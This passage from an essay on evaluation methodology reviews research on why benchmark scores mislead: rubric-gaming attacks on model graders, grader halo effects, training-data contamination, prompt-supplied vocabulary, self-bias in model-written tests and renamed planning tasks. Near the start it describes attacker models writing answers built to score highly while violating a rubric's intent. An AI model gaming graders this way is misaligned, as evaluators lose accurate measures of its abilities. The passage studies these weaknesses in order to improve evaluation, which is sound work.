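*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test with many answers written to exploit a rubric. An "attacker" model received the text of a criterion and wrote an answer meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A grader scored the answer. A third model, which knew neither the score nor the attacker's strategy, decided whether the answer was a real exploit. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that scored highly and that the third model judged to be real exploits.

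The rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0% after the researchers rewrote the criteria. Their edits included listing things that should not earn credit, capping the score when something essential was missing, and replacing abstract qualities with observable ones. In the ledger benchmark, "identifies the open debt" might become "names a specific claim and explains what evidence for it is missing; the term *open debt* earns nothing by itself".

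These figures cover all kinds of exploits, including invented facts, not only borrowed terms. They also describe a determined attacker who can read the criteria, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary answer fools a grader. They do show that careful wording removes only some of the weakness.

Agreement among graders was again a poor guide to the problem, because graders can agree by all accepting the same empty answer. The edits left Krippendorff's alpha almost unchanged, at 0.519 compared with 0.531. When Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, the method with the highest agreement did not produce the rubrics that were hardest to game.

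The warning can also go in the grader's instructions. *QUBRIC* (2026), which concerns training models on rubric scores, includes a prompt that tells the grader to score concepts, not exact terms. If a criterion mentions the "surface-area-to-volume ratio", the grader should also accept the observation that smaller objects have proportionally more surface. The prompt also forbids credit for a concept if the grader would have to fill gaps in the answer.

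The two instructions correct opposite errors. Telling the grader to accept other wording protects writers who reason well in plain English, while telling it not to fill gaps should deny credit to writers who supply only the label. A benchmark that adopted just the first instruction might become more generous to plain answers but no stricter with answers that supply only the label. Both instructions depend on the grader's ability to apply a criterion by its meaning.

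### Reversing the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this ability with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, as the grader. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench, had another model rewrite a criterion for each to require the opposite, and checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The grader then judged the same answers under both versions of each criterion.

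When the criterion was reversed, the grader's verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma 7B and 32.2% for answers by Llama 3.1 8B. In most cases (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama), the answer failed both times. A vocabulary halo should lead the grader to pass the answer both times, because the answer contains the same medical terms whichever way the criterion points, but that happened in just 0.8% of cases for Gemma and 3.1% for Llama.

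Some of those double failures may be correct. If one criterion rewards advice to see a doctor and the reversed one rewards advice not to, an answer that never mentions doctors should fail both. The low reversal rates therefore overstate the grader's mistakes unless each reversed criterion was true exactly when the original was false.

A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. A model wrote one answer to meet the criterion and another to violate it, and the grader judged each separately. The results for 493 pairs were:

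| Grader's verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Passed both answers | 21.7% |
| Failed both answers | 22.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |

An answer written to violate a criterion may still use its terms, and this could have led the grader to pass both answers in some pairs. But ordinary grading errors would produce about as many such pairs. The grader passed 59% of the answers meant to pass and 40% of those meant to fail. If its mistakes on the two answers in a pair were unrelated, it would pass both in about 23.5% of pairs, slightly more than it did. The results therefore show no sign that the wording of particular criteria led to undeserved passes.

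The researchers also trained a text classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passes and failures, was between 0.80 and 0.88 for the four models whose answers the grader had judged, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the wording of a rubric carries information about the verdict.

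A classifier can predict the grader's verdicts, but a fair grader's verdicts would also be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most medical answers recommend seeing a doctor, but fewer give the right dose of a second-choice drug. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would show how much of its success comes from these differences in difficulty.

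All of these results concern one small grader, and the paper lists a sampling setting that adds randomness to its models' output. The results are good evidence that this grader often fails to apply a criterion properly, but not that it gives credit for vocabulary.

### Comparing models with trained raters

Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking measured the halo effect in Thorndike's broader sense. The audit doesn't separate the influence of vocabulary from that of neat organisation or a confident tone, any of which could create a favourable overall impression.

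Twelve models scored Portuguese practice essays on five skills. After adjustment for essay quality, the correlation between a model's sub-scores averaged 0.264. The figure for trained people was 0.148, but it came from English essays scored with a different rubric. The difference narrowly met the threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance for saying that models show more halo than people.

Sunkavalli then had models score the same English essays as the people, on the same traits, and the result changed direction:

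| English essay set | Models, median | Models, range | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each set, the more halo-prone of the two people showed at least as much halo as any model. The audit therefore provides no credible evidence that models are worse than trained raters in this respect, but it doesn't show that they are better. The halo scores depend on how the analyst adjusts for quality. The same people's scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models, and from 0.36 to 0.59 with the models included. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and calls for a new comparison with the same essays and a plan registered in advance.

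One remedy that did work was asking for each sub-score in a separate request. This cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among six of the cheaper models, five of which improved. The result supports Rao and Callison-Burch's choice to have graders judge one criterion at a time.

### Vocabulary supplied by the prompt

A model can learn a benchmark's vocabulary in training or get it from the prompt. İşcan's skill put the labels that the rubric would reward into the model's prompt. A developer who pasted a summary of ledger theory into Model A's prompt would do the same. Such priming can raise a score even if the model learns nothing useful from the summary.

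O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, proposes a simple control that works when a score depends on whether the answer contains certain names. The evaluator calculates the score that an exact copy of the supplied text would receive:

copy ceiling = target names in the prompt / all target names

gain over copy = share of target names in the answer − copy ceiling

Suppose a longer ledger rubric lists five terms and the summary in the prompt contains four of them, so the copy ceiling is 0.8. If Model A's answer uses only those four terms, it scores 0.8 and its gain over copy is zero. An answer that uses three of the four and adds the fifth from memory gets the same score and gain. O'Hare therefore recommends reporting four counts: the terms that appear in both the prompt and the answer, only in the prompt, only in the answer, and in neither.

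O'Hare tested this with 510 questions about the contents of a database of 8,146 concepts, such as which component a given technology requires. Ten models answered with and without a relevant extract from the database. On average, they gave 26.5% of the target names without the extract and about 92% with it. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because copying out the extract would have scored 96.4%, which is 2.2 to 6.7 points more than each model scored with it.

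The counts for all ten models together were:

| | Name in the answer | Name missing from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | 9,865 | 735 |
| Name not in the prompt | 3 | 757 |

(The pooled table gives a copy ceiling of 93.3%. The 96.4% is an average over questions, which have different numbers of target names.)

When the prompt didn't contain a name, the models almost never produced it. Those names may have been unusually hard, or the models may have stopped drawing on their training data once they had a text to work from. Either way, the score with the extract mostly measures what O'Hare put in the prompt.

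"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, because an answer can score higher than a copy by adding names from memory. A low gain doesn't prove that the model merely copied. In O'Hare's example, the prompt says that Project A uses Module B and that Module B requires Component C. A model asked which component Project A needs has to combine the two facts, but "Component C" is already in the prompt, so good reasoning and blind copying get the same score.

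O'Hare had GPT-4.1 check 240 cases in which an answer had received credit for a name that was in the prompt. GPT-4.1 judged that the answer also stated the correct relation between the concepts in 233 of them. Empty name-dropping was therefore rare on these questions, although no person checked the verdicts and the models could have copied the relations along with the names. A label such as "open debt" is easier to use without substance, because it doesn't commit the writer to a checkable fact.

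The scoring had one weakness that resembles a vocabulary halo. In 208 of the credited cases, the target name was part of the name of the thing the question asked about, so an answer could earn credit by restating the question. The sample contained seven such cases, and the credit was justified in only four.

İşcan's label-only answer and O'Hare's copy are both controls that measure the score someone can get by only repeating the supplied words. O'Hare's needs no grader and gives the same result every time, but it works only when answers are scored by matching names. If a language model does the grading, the evaluator has to submit the copied text as an answer and see how many points it gets.

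Rewording a question can also change how much of the benchmark's vocabulary the prompt contains. O'Hare had GPT-4.1 rephrase the questions without the words in the database's titles. The copy ceiling fell from 96.4% to 32.8%, because the system that chose the extracts searched for matching words and now often retrieved the wrong extracts. An evaluator who renames a benchmark's terms should therefore check what the prompt contains before attributing a lower score to the model.

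In a separate study of 114 questions, a model grader rated the quality of one model's answers 0.27 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 5, when the model was given O'Hare's extracts. But in a follow-up, answers also scored higher with extracts meant for a different question than with no extract, much as İşcan's placebo had helped the small coding model. For questions about the database, the grader's reference answers came from the same source as the extracts, so even an irrelevant extract could have led the model to use wording closer to the reference. O'Hare's controls don't test that explanation, but adding an extract of the same length from an unrelated source would.

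## How training on a test's task or theory raises scores

Training can expose a model to a benchmark's terms months before the test, while a prompt can do so just before it. Training can also supply the questions, the answer format or the theory behind the test. Some of this is ordinary learning. Whether the higher score is misleading depends on what the model was exposed to and what its developer claims the score measures.

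### Four kinds of exposure

Model A could meet the invented ledger benchmark in training in four ways:

| Exposure | What Model A sees | What it can fairly learn | When the score misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | The speed-camera question with a full-mark answer | Little beyond that answer | Almost always |
| Near-copies | The same problem about a hospital after an unusually bad year | That bad years tend to be followed by better ones | When readers assume it would do as well on problems with no near-copy |
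| Task format | Other problems, answered under the rubric's four headings | What the test asks for | When rival models had less practice |
| Theory | Textbooks on ledger theory | A better way of reasoning | When it can explain the theory but not use it |

Only training on the test items plainly breaks the rules. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat training on the task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers do it openly by adding question-and-answer data to a model's early training. Others do it less visibly by checking which training texts raise benchmark scores and choosing those.

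*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exam-oriented competence from ability that carries over to unseen tasks. After enough practice on ledger problems, Model A could do well on them without reasoning any more carefully on other tasks.

### Near-copies of test questions

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses the same problem stated in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on such items soft contamination. They count a training item as a near-copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data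 of the model Olmo 3 contains a different program that does the same thing.

The researchers searched 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the later training data. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, to find the closest matches for each test question. A language model then classified which matches were near-copies. It identified at least one for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The filters developers normally use would have missed most of them. All the tested filters combined removed 10.87% of the near-copies for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

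Almost any large collection of code shows how to flatten a list, so the MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. The CodeForces figure is less certain. A problem counts as contaminated if one of up to 500 candidate matches is a near-copy, so even a small rate of false alarms can inflate the figure. A manual check found that the model had wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't near-copies. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed some of these errors. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first model also missed many real near-copies.

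The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

To see what near-copies do to a score, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions and then tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training. Before this training, Olmo scored 66.0% on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories, and 46.4% on MBPP. Afterwards it scored:

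| Extra training | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Near-copies | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that aren't copies | not applicable | 65.3–68.6% | not applicable | 48.8% |

On MuSR, training on the exact test question raised scores almost no more than training on other questions from the same benchmark. The gain therefore seems to come more from Olmo learning how to handle this type of question than from memorizing the answers. The last row suggests that training on a similar topic isn't enough. But some of the gain may come from Claude's worked reasoning, since a better teacher model raised scores further.

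Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it reaches unseen questions in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence for shallow gains is mixed. The related test for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. Its score stayed flat, but a real improvement could easily go undetected on a test this hard for the model. The related test for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Training on near-copies of MBPP raised Olmo's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger rise than on MBPP itself, so the near-copies seem to have worked as ordinary programming practice. On ZebraLogic, near-copies barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

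The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of near-copies, which they estimated from the MBPP search to be about 4 in 10,000 training examples for any given test question. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four near-copies for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without near-copies.

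Calling the dose "realistic" needs some qualification, because it comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no near-copies of MuSR in Olmo's data. Covering all 125 questions at this dose also made MuSR puzzles 5% of the training examples. Olmo showed no gap after five passes, and part of the later gap appeared because the score of the model trained without near-copies fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Two Qwen models are better evidence, since they already showed a clear effect after five passes.

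Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run this search on their models. Song and colleagues propose an indirect check. In some runs, one copy of a model passes a full question to another copy, which answers it. In other runs, one or more copies each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant details, and the answering copy sees only the result. If the benchmark wasn't in the training data, the damaged versions shouldn't produce better scores than the full one, but for several models they sometimes did.

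Song and colleagues think the damaged fragments may together trigger recall of the benchmark. A simpler possibility is that several copies rewriting a question do more work on it than one copy passing it on, and may solve part of it. The test also used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### Practice with the format

If practice raises scores, a model that has had more practice will look better than an equally able one that has had less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much this affects comparisons between older and newer models. They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on the exam questions in MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K. Base models haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

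The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point below which models only guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, about when developers began to report including task-like data in pretraining, and 0 for older models. θ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older models that used the same computation, which was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

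Next, the researchers gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from this, which suggests the newer ones had already had similar training.

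The researchers also gave this training only to copies of the older models. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Newer models had led the older ones by similar amounts, so this training can produce a gap of about that size.

The most convincing evidence that format matters comes from ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. In the usual version of both tests, the model isn't given a list of options. Instead, the testing program calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. Newer models had no clear lead over older ones in this version. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. The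 questions were the same in both versions, so memorised answers can't easily explain a lead that appears in only one of them.

Much of the lead on MMLU, then, probably came from skill at multiple-choice questions. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because models may well learn some maths from 600,000 maths problems, along with the format. In that case, the older models caught up partly by getting better at maths, and the newer models had been better at it, but only by an amount that modest training could match. Either way, the lead is poor evidence that newer models had learned more from the rest of their training. The comparison also holds computation constant, so it doesn't imply that a small old model is as good as a large new one.

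### Shared words

Practice with a task usually brings its vocabulary along. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* by Chung and Kim (2026) looks at the words separately, by asking whether models score higher when their training text uses words about as often as the benchmark does. The measure is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of the word in the benchmark) × log(share of the word in the training text)

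The sum covers every word in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark contains only "debt" and "balance", equally often. If each makes up one word in 8 of the training text, the cross-entropy is 3 (with base-2 logarithms). If each makes up one word in 32, it is 5. A lower cross-entropy means a closer match.

Chung and Kim trained models with 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of web text, then tested them on ten benchmarks. These are some of the results for 1.33-billion-parameter models trained on 26 billion tokens:

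| Training text | ARC Easy: cross-entropy | ARC Easy: score | HellaSwag: cross-entropy | HellaSwag: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.9% | 11.20 | 40.2% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.2% | 11.06 | 40.8% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.6% | 11.04 | 41.3% |

The ranking of the datasets reverses between the two tests. FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, matches the science questions in ARC Easy best and gives the highest score there. C4, an older collection that researchers generally rate lower, matches HellaSwag best and gives the highest score there by a small margin. So text quality alone doesn't explain the pattern.

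It still doesn't show that the words caused the higher scores. A page that uses "photosynthesis" often probably also explains photosynthesis, so word overlap may simply measure how much a text teaches about the test's subject. With only three collections to rank, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, and tests on similar subjects will tend to rank the collections the same way. Each collection also contains about 99.9% of the words in these benchmarks, so the collections differ in how often a model saw each word, not in whether it saw the word at all.

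The pattern does not hold on some tests. On BLiMP, where a model must identify the grammatical sentence in a pair, DCLM had the highest word overlap but produced a score of only 61%, compared with about 80% and 81% for the other two. Word overlap also did not predict how well a model did in languages other than English.

Chung and Kim suggest raising benchmark scores by adding generated sentences that contain a benchmark's rarer words to the training text. The same method could also test whether vocabulary exposure has an effect by itself. If the sentences used the words without teaching anything about them and scores still rose, the increase would be due to exposure to the words. Any such effect would be separate from a vocabulary halo, because these benchmarks have answer keys.

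### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A model trained on a lot of text about a theory may be able to explain it but not apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this problem after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produces words that don't rhyme, and when asked to check them, it correctly says that they don't.

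Mancoridis and colleagues begin with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. Suppose H contains every way that people interpret a concept, including the correct one. They define a keystone as a smallest set of questions that only the correct interpretation in H answers without error. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model might have an interpretation outside H, and then a perfect score on the keystone guarantees nothing about its other answers.

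To measure how often this happens, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to decide whether something was an example of it, write an example, or edit one. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

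These rates aren't all on the same scale. A model that guesses on the yes/no classification questions gets half of them right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions to make guessing score 1. The 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The models were better at classifying examples than at writing them, even though the reported rate is higher for classifying.

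A single definition is arguably a weak test of understanding, even for a person. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystones, which also required correct answers to some classification questions, and checked whether the model then got ten more right. The longer keystones helped only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, which a model that is right 95% of the time would meet in only about 60% of attempts.

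Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But examples can't show how often people would fail. Some of the questions also involve judgment, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. It would help to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

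The study also includes two automated tests. In one, a model writes something that is or isn't an example of a concept, then judges its own work in a separate request. The average rate of contradiction was 0.22, on a scale where guessing scores 1. In the other, the model writes new questions about a concept, writes correct and slightly incorrect answers to them, and grades those answers. The average failure rate on this test was 0.62.

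Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound, because a model can wrongly accept its own mistakes. But the figure could also be too high, because if a model tries to write a wrong answer and accidentally writes a right one, grading that answer correctly counts as a failure. The two tests probably don't measure the same weakness, since they rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely contradicted itself in the first test (0.09) but had the highest failure rate in the second (0.86), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 in the first and 0.36 in the second.

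Even with these doubts, the main experiment is good evidence that defining a concept correctly doesn't prove a model can use it. The rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025. The study also didn't vary how much the models had read about each concept, so it can't show whether more exposure to a theory widens or narrows the gap between explaining and applying it.

### Tests whose theory is in the training data

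The same gap could affect tests of a model's character. Many personality questionnaires and their scoring rules are public, so a model may have learned in training that agreeing with a statement about enjoying parties counts towards extraversion. It can then produce a coherent profile by recalling which statements belong together. The profile would look reliable by the usual statistics but might be a poor guide to how the model writes to its users.

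People can fake a questionnaire too. But psychologists have compared people's answers with their behaviour for decades, and those comparisons don't automatically apply to a model. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about exams also holds for questionnaires, because one designed around how people answer may not work for a model that answers differently.

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose a developer trains a model on written principles, including one to report its own mistakes. An evaluator then asks the model what an AI system should do if it finds an error in work it has already handed over. The model can get full marks by repeating the principle. A harder test would be to give the model a long task in which it is likely to make an error, then check the records to see whether it told the user.

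In this case the developer wants the model to learn the principles, so the exposure isn't cheating. The score is misleading only if readers take a correct statement of a principle as evidence that the model follows it.

Such training plausibly changes behaviour as well as wording. A model that works through a problem in writing can recall a principle and apply it before it acts. Practice can also improve performance on material the model didn't train on, as when training on near-copies of MBPP improved Olmo's HumanEval score. Wording can't explain that gain, because programs have to run correctly to pass.

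The comparison has limits, because reporting a mistake requires little skill. The difficulty is that it may conflict with something else the model has learned to do, such as finishing a task or pleasing the user. None of these experiments trained a model on principles and then observed what it did when following them conflicted with such a goal. They make it plausible that such training affects behaviour, but they can't show how much.

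A direct study would train one of two identical copies of a model on the principles. Both copies would then answer questions worded in the principles' terms, answer questions about the same situations in unfamiliar terms, and carry out tasks in which those situations arise. If the trained copy did better only on the familiar questions, it would have learned the wording. If it also did better on the unfamiliar questions but not on the tasks, it would have learned the theory without acting on it. The developer needs evidence that the trained copy behaves better in the tasks.

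### When a model writes the test

A model can also have an advantage on a benchmark it wrote. The questions may cover subjects it handles well or use phrasing familiar to it, and the answer key may contain its own mistakes. Developers increasingly use models to write benchmarks because hiring people is slow and expensive, particularly for languages with few speakers online.

In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied self-bias by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate texts from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English. In some runs a model wrote the source texts, in others it graded translations of human-written texts, and in others it did both. When a model only wrote the texts, a separate automatic metric graded the translations.

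The researchers ranked the three translations of each text from 1 to 3. They measured bias as the difference between a model's average rank when it wrote or graded the test itself and its average rank when the other two did. The table shows how many places each model gained:

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grades translations of people's texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
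| Writes the texts and grades the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases add up and amplify each other. All three models gained more from writing and grading than from writing alone, but Gemini and GPT gained even more from grading alone. If the biases simply added up, GPT would have gained 0.68 places from doing both, not 0.29. Only Claude's gain was larger than the sum. The grading-only runs used different texts, so these figures neither support nor disprove the conclusion. To settle the question, both kinds of grader would have to grade the same set of texts.

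Part of the advantage a model gets from writing the test texts comes from choosing sentences that are easy to translate. In the standard set-up, the model writes a text and its reference translation together, which encourages it to avoid sentences it can't translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translating them at the same time, the metric's error score for the translations rose from 2.73 to 8.49. The models still favoured themselves in this version, so easy sentences can't be the only cause.

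The researchers also suspect that the models repeat themselves in languages they know poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained phrases that recurred ten times or more. Gemini's bias was 0.40 places with its 50 most repetitive texts and 0.25 with its 50 least repetitive, but GPT's bias barely changed (0.28 to 0.27). When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, their bias was below 0.15 places and sometimes slightly negative.

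Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, tested seven models on questions with definite answers, so no grader had to judge the quality of a reply. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models to adjust for test difficulty. They defined bias as the increase in this ratio from a human-made benchmark to one the model wrote itself. Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests. A model that scores 66% on the human-made test and 72% on its own has ratios of 1.10 and 1.20, so its bias is 0.10.

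The average bias was 0.103 on maths and 0.058 on questions like those in MMLU. To find out where it came from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

| Source of bias | What the model supplied | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | New wording for people's questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | The questions, with someone else's wording and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
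| Wrong labels | The answer key for people's questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answers in the key were by far the largest source. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key will often give the same answer when it takes the test, and the program check will mark that answer correct.

Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias on maths and 80% on language understanding to wrong labels. Those are shares of the sum of the three effects, which is larger than the total bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 on maths). The effects must overlap, so the percentages are only a rough guide, though the effects rank in the same order on both tests. The question-domain figure is the least certain because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded the questions and supplied the answers, which people were supposed to do.

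The small effect of style is relevant to vocabulary exposure because a model that rewords a question can put it in terms it knows well. On maths, rewording raised the ratio by only about 0.02. But the rewording kept the meaning of each question, and the tests gave credit only for the final answer. Familiar wording has more chances to raise the score on a benchmark that awards marks for using a theory's terms.

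## Testing with held-out vocabulary

Held-out vocabulary is alternative wording for a test that didn't appear in the model's training data or prompt. Repeating the test in this wording is one way to find out how much of a score comes from familiar wording. If Model A reasons carefully, it should do about as well on the ledger benchmark when the questions don't mention debts or balances.

### Rewriting a test

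The first step is to list the terms that belong to the theory. Someone can do this by hand for a small theory, by going through the questions and the rubric, but a program can help with a whole field. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) extract about 300 key phrases from the abstracts of a field's papers, after removing general academic words such as "framework" and merging phrases that mean nearly the same. They then look for words associated with each phrase, and one version of the method drops any word associated with more than half of the phrases.

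This method was designed to test what models know about a field, and using it here would need some care. Ledger theorists probably write "debt" on every page, so the filter might drop the theory's most important word for being too common. Someone who knows the theory should check the word list.

The next step is to replace each term, either with a paraphrase or with an invented word and its definition. Suppose a ledger question gives the town council's argument: accidents fell after the cameras went up, so the cameras work. It could then ask:

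| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | Which claim in the council's argument is an open debt? |
| Paraphrase | Which claim in the council's argument still lacks support? |
| Invented word | A *morvel* is a claim that still lacks support. Which claim in the council's argument is a morvel? |

All three versions have the same answer (that the cameras work) and the same reasoning behind it. But the original is harder for a model that has never read about ledger theory, because only the other two explain what to look for. Adding the definition to the original fixes this.

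The new wording also has to keep the links between terms. If the theory defines a closing balance in terms of open debts, the replacement for "closing balance" has to be defined in terms of morvels. The rubric needs the same changes as the questions, or a grader may fail a good answer for not mentioning a debt. People should then work through both versions to confirm that the versions require the same steps and have the same answers. None of this stops a grader from favouring its own answers, so the evaluator still needs an unrelated grader.

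*SynthWorlds* applies the same idea on a larger scale. It builds two collections of documents with the same structure of connected facts, one about real things and one with invented names, so that knowledge of the real world helps only with the first.

### Blocksworld under other names

The best-known renamed test, Mystery Blocksworld, comes from AI planning. It is based on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time until they match a target arrangement. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues kept the rules and changed the names.

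*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) renames picking up a block "Attack" and stacking it on another "Overcome". A model may attack an object only when "Province" (the block has nothing on top), "Planet" (the block is on the table) and "Harmony" (the hand is empty) all hold. *PlanBench* (2022), the same group's larger benchmark, also has versions that use random strings as names. An ordinary planning program treats all these versions as identical because it uses only the rules.

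*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares Mystery Blocksworld to the "wug test", in which a psychologist asked children for the plural of an invented noun, "wug". A child who answers "wugs" must know the rule for forming plurals, because nobody can have taught them the word.

The group's first results appeared in a February 2023 version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. The best of three models from the GPT-3 era found the shortest plan for only 8 of 600 problems with misleading names. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery versions, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

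Newer models lose much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems, 45 for each of eight kinds of planning puzzle, and replaced every name with a random string. A program checked the plans:

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
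| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

These problems are much harder than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks where PlanBench has at most five. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones, a drop small enough that chance may account for part of it. On one kind of puzzle, Transport, it solved four more with random names.

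The score also understates the effect of renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. With a lower limit, it would probably have failed more of them.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 with the original names, and 25, 19, 15 and 16 with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names replaced. The sample is too small to conclude much from the individual steps, but the overall fall from 67.5% to 40.0% is probably real.

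Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names. Their design rules out harder puzzles as the cause, since the rules and the shortest plans stayed the same. But a model can also fail by miscopying an odd string, or by writing a correct plan with the old names, which the checking program rejects.

Learning a benchmark's original names can interfere with a model's answers when the names change. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained to solve planning problems in their ordinary wording. It scored 0% on renamed Blocksworld problems, and it tended to ignore the new names and write actions from the original puzzle. Translating those answers into the new names before checking them would show whether the plans themselves were bad or only the names were wrong.

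### Linguistics problems in disguise

Planning problems have formal rules, so their terms are easy to rename without changing the answer. Ordinary language is harder to disguise, but in *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) disguised 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new phrases.

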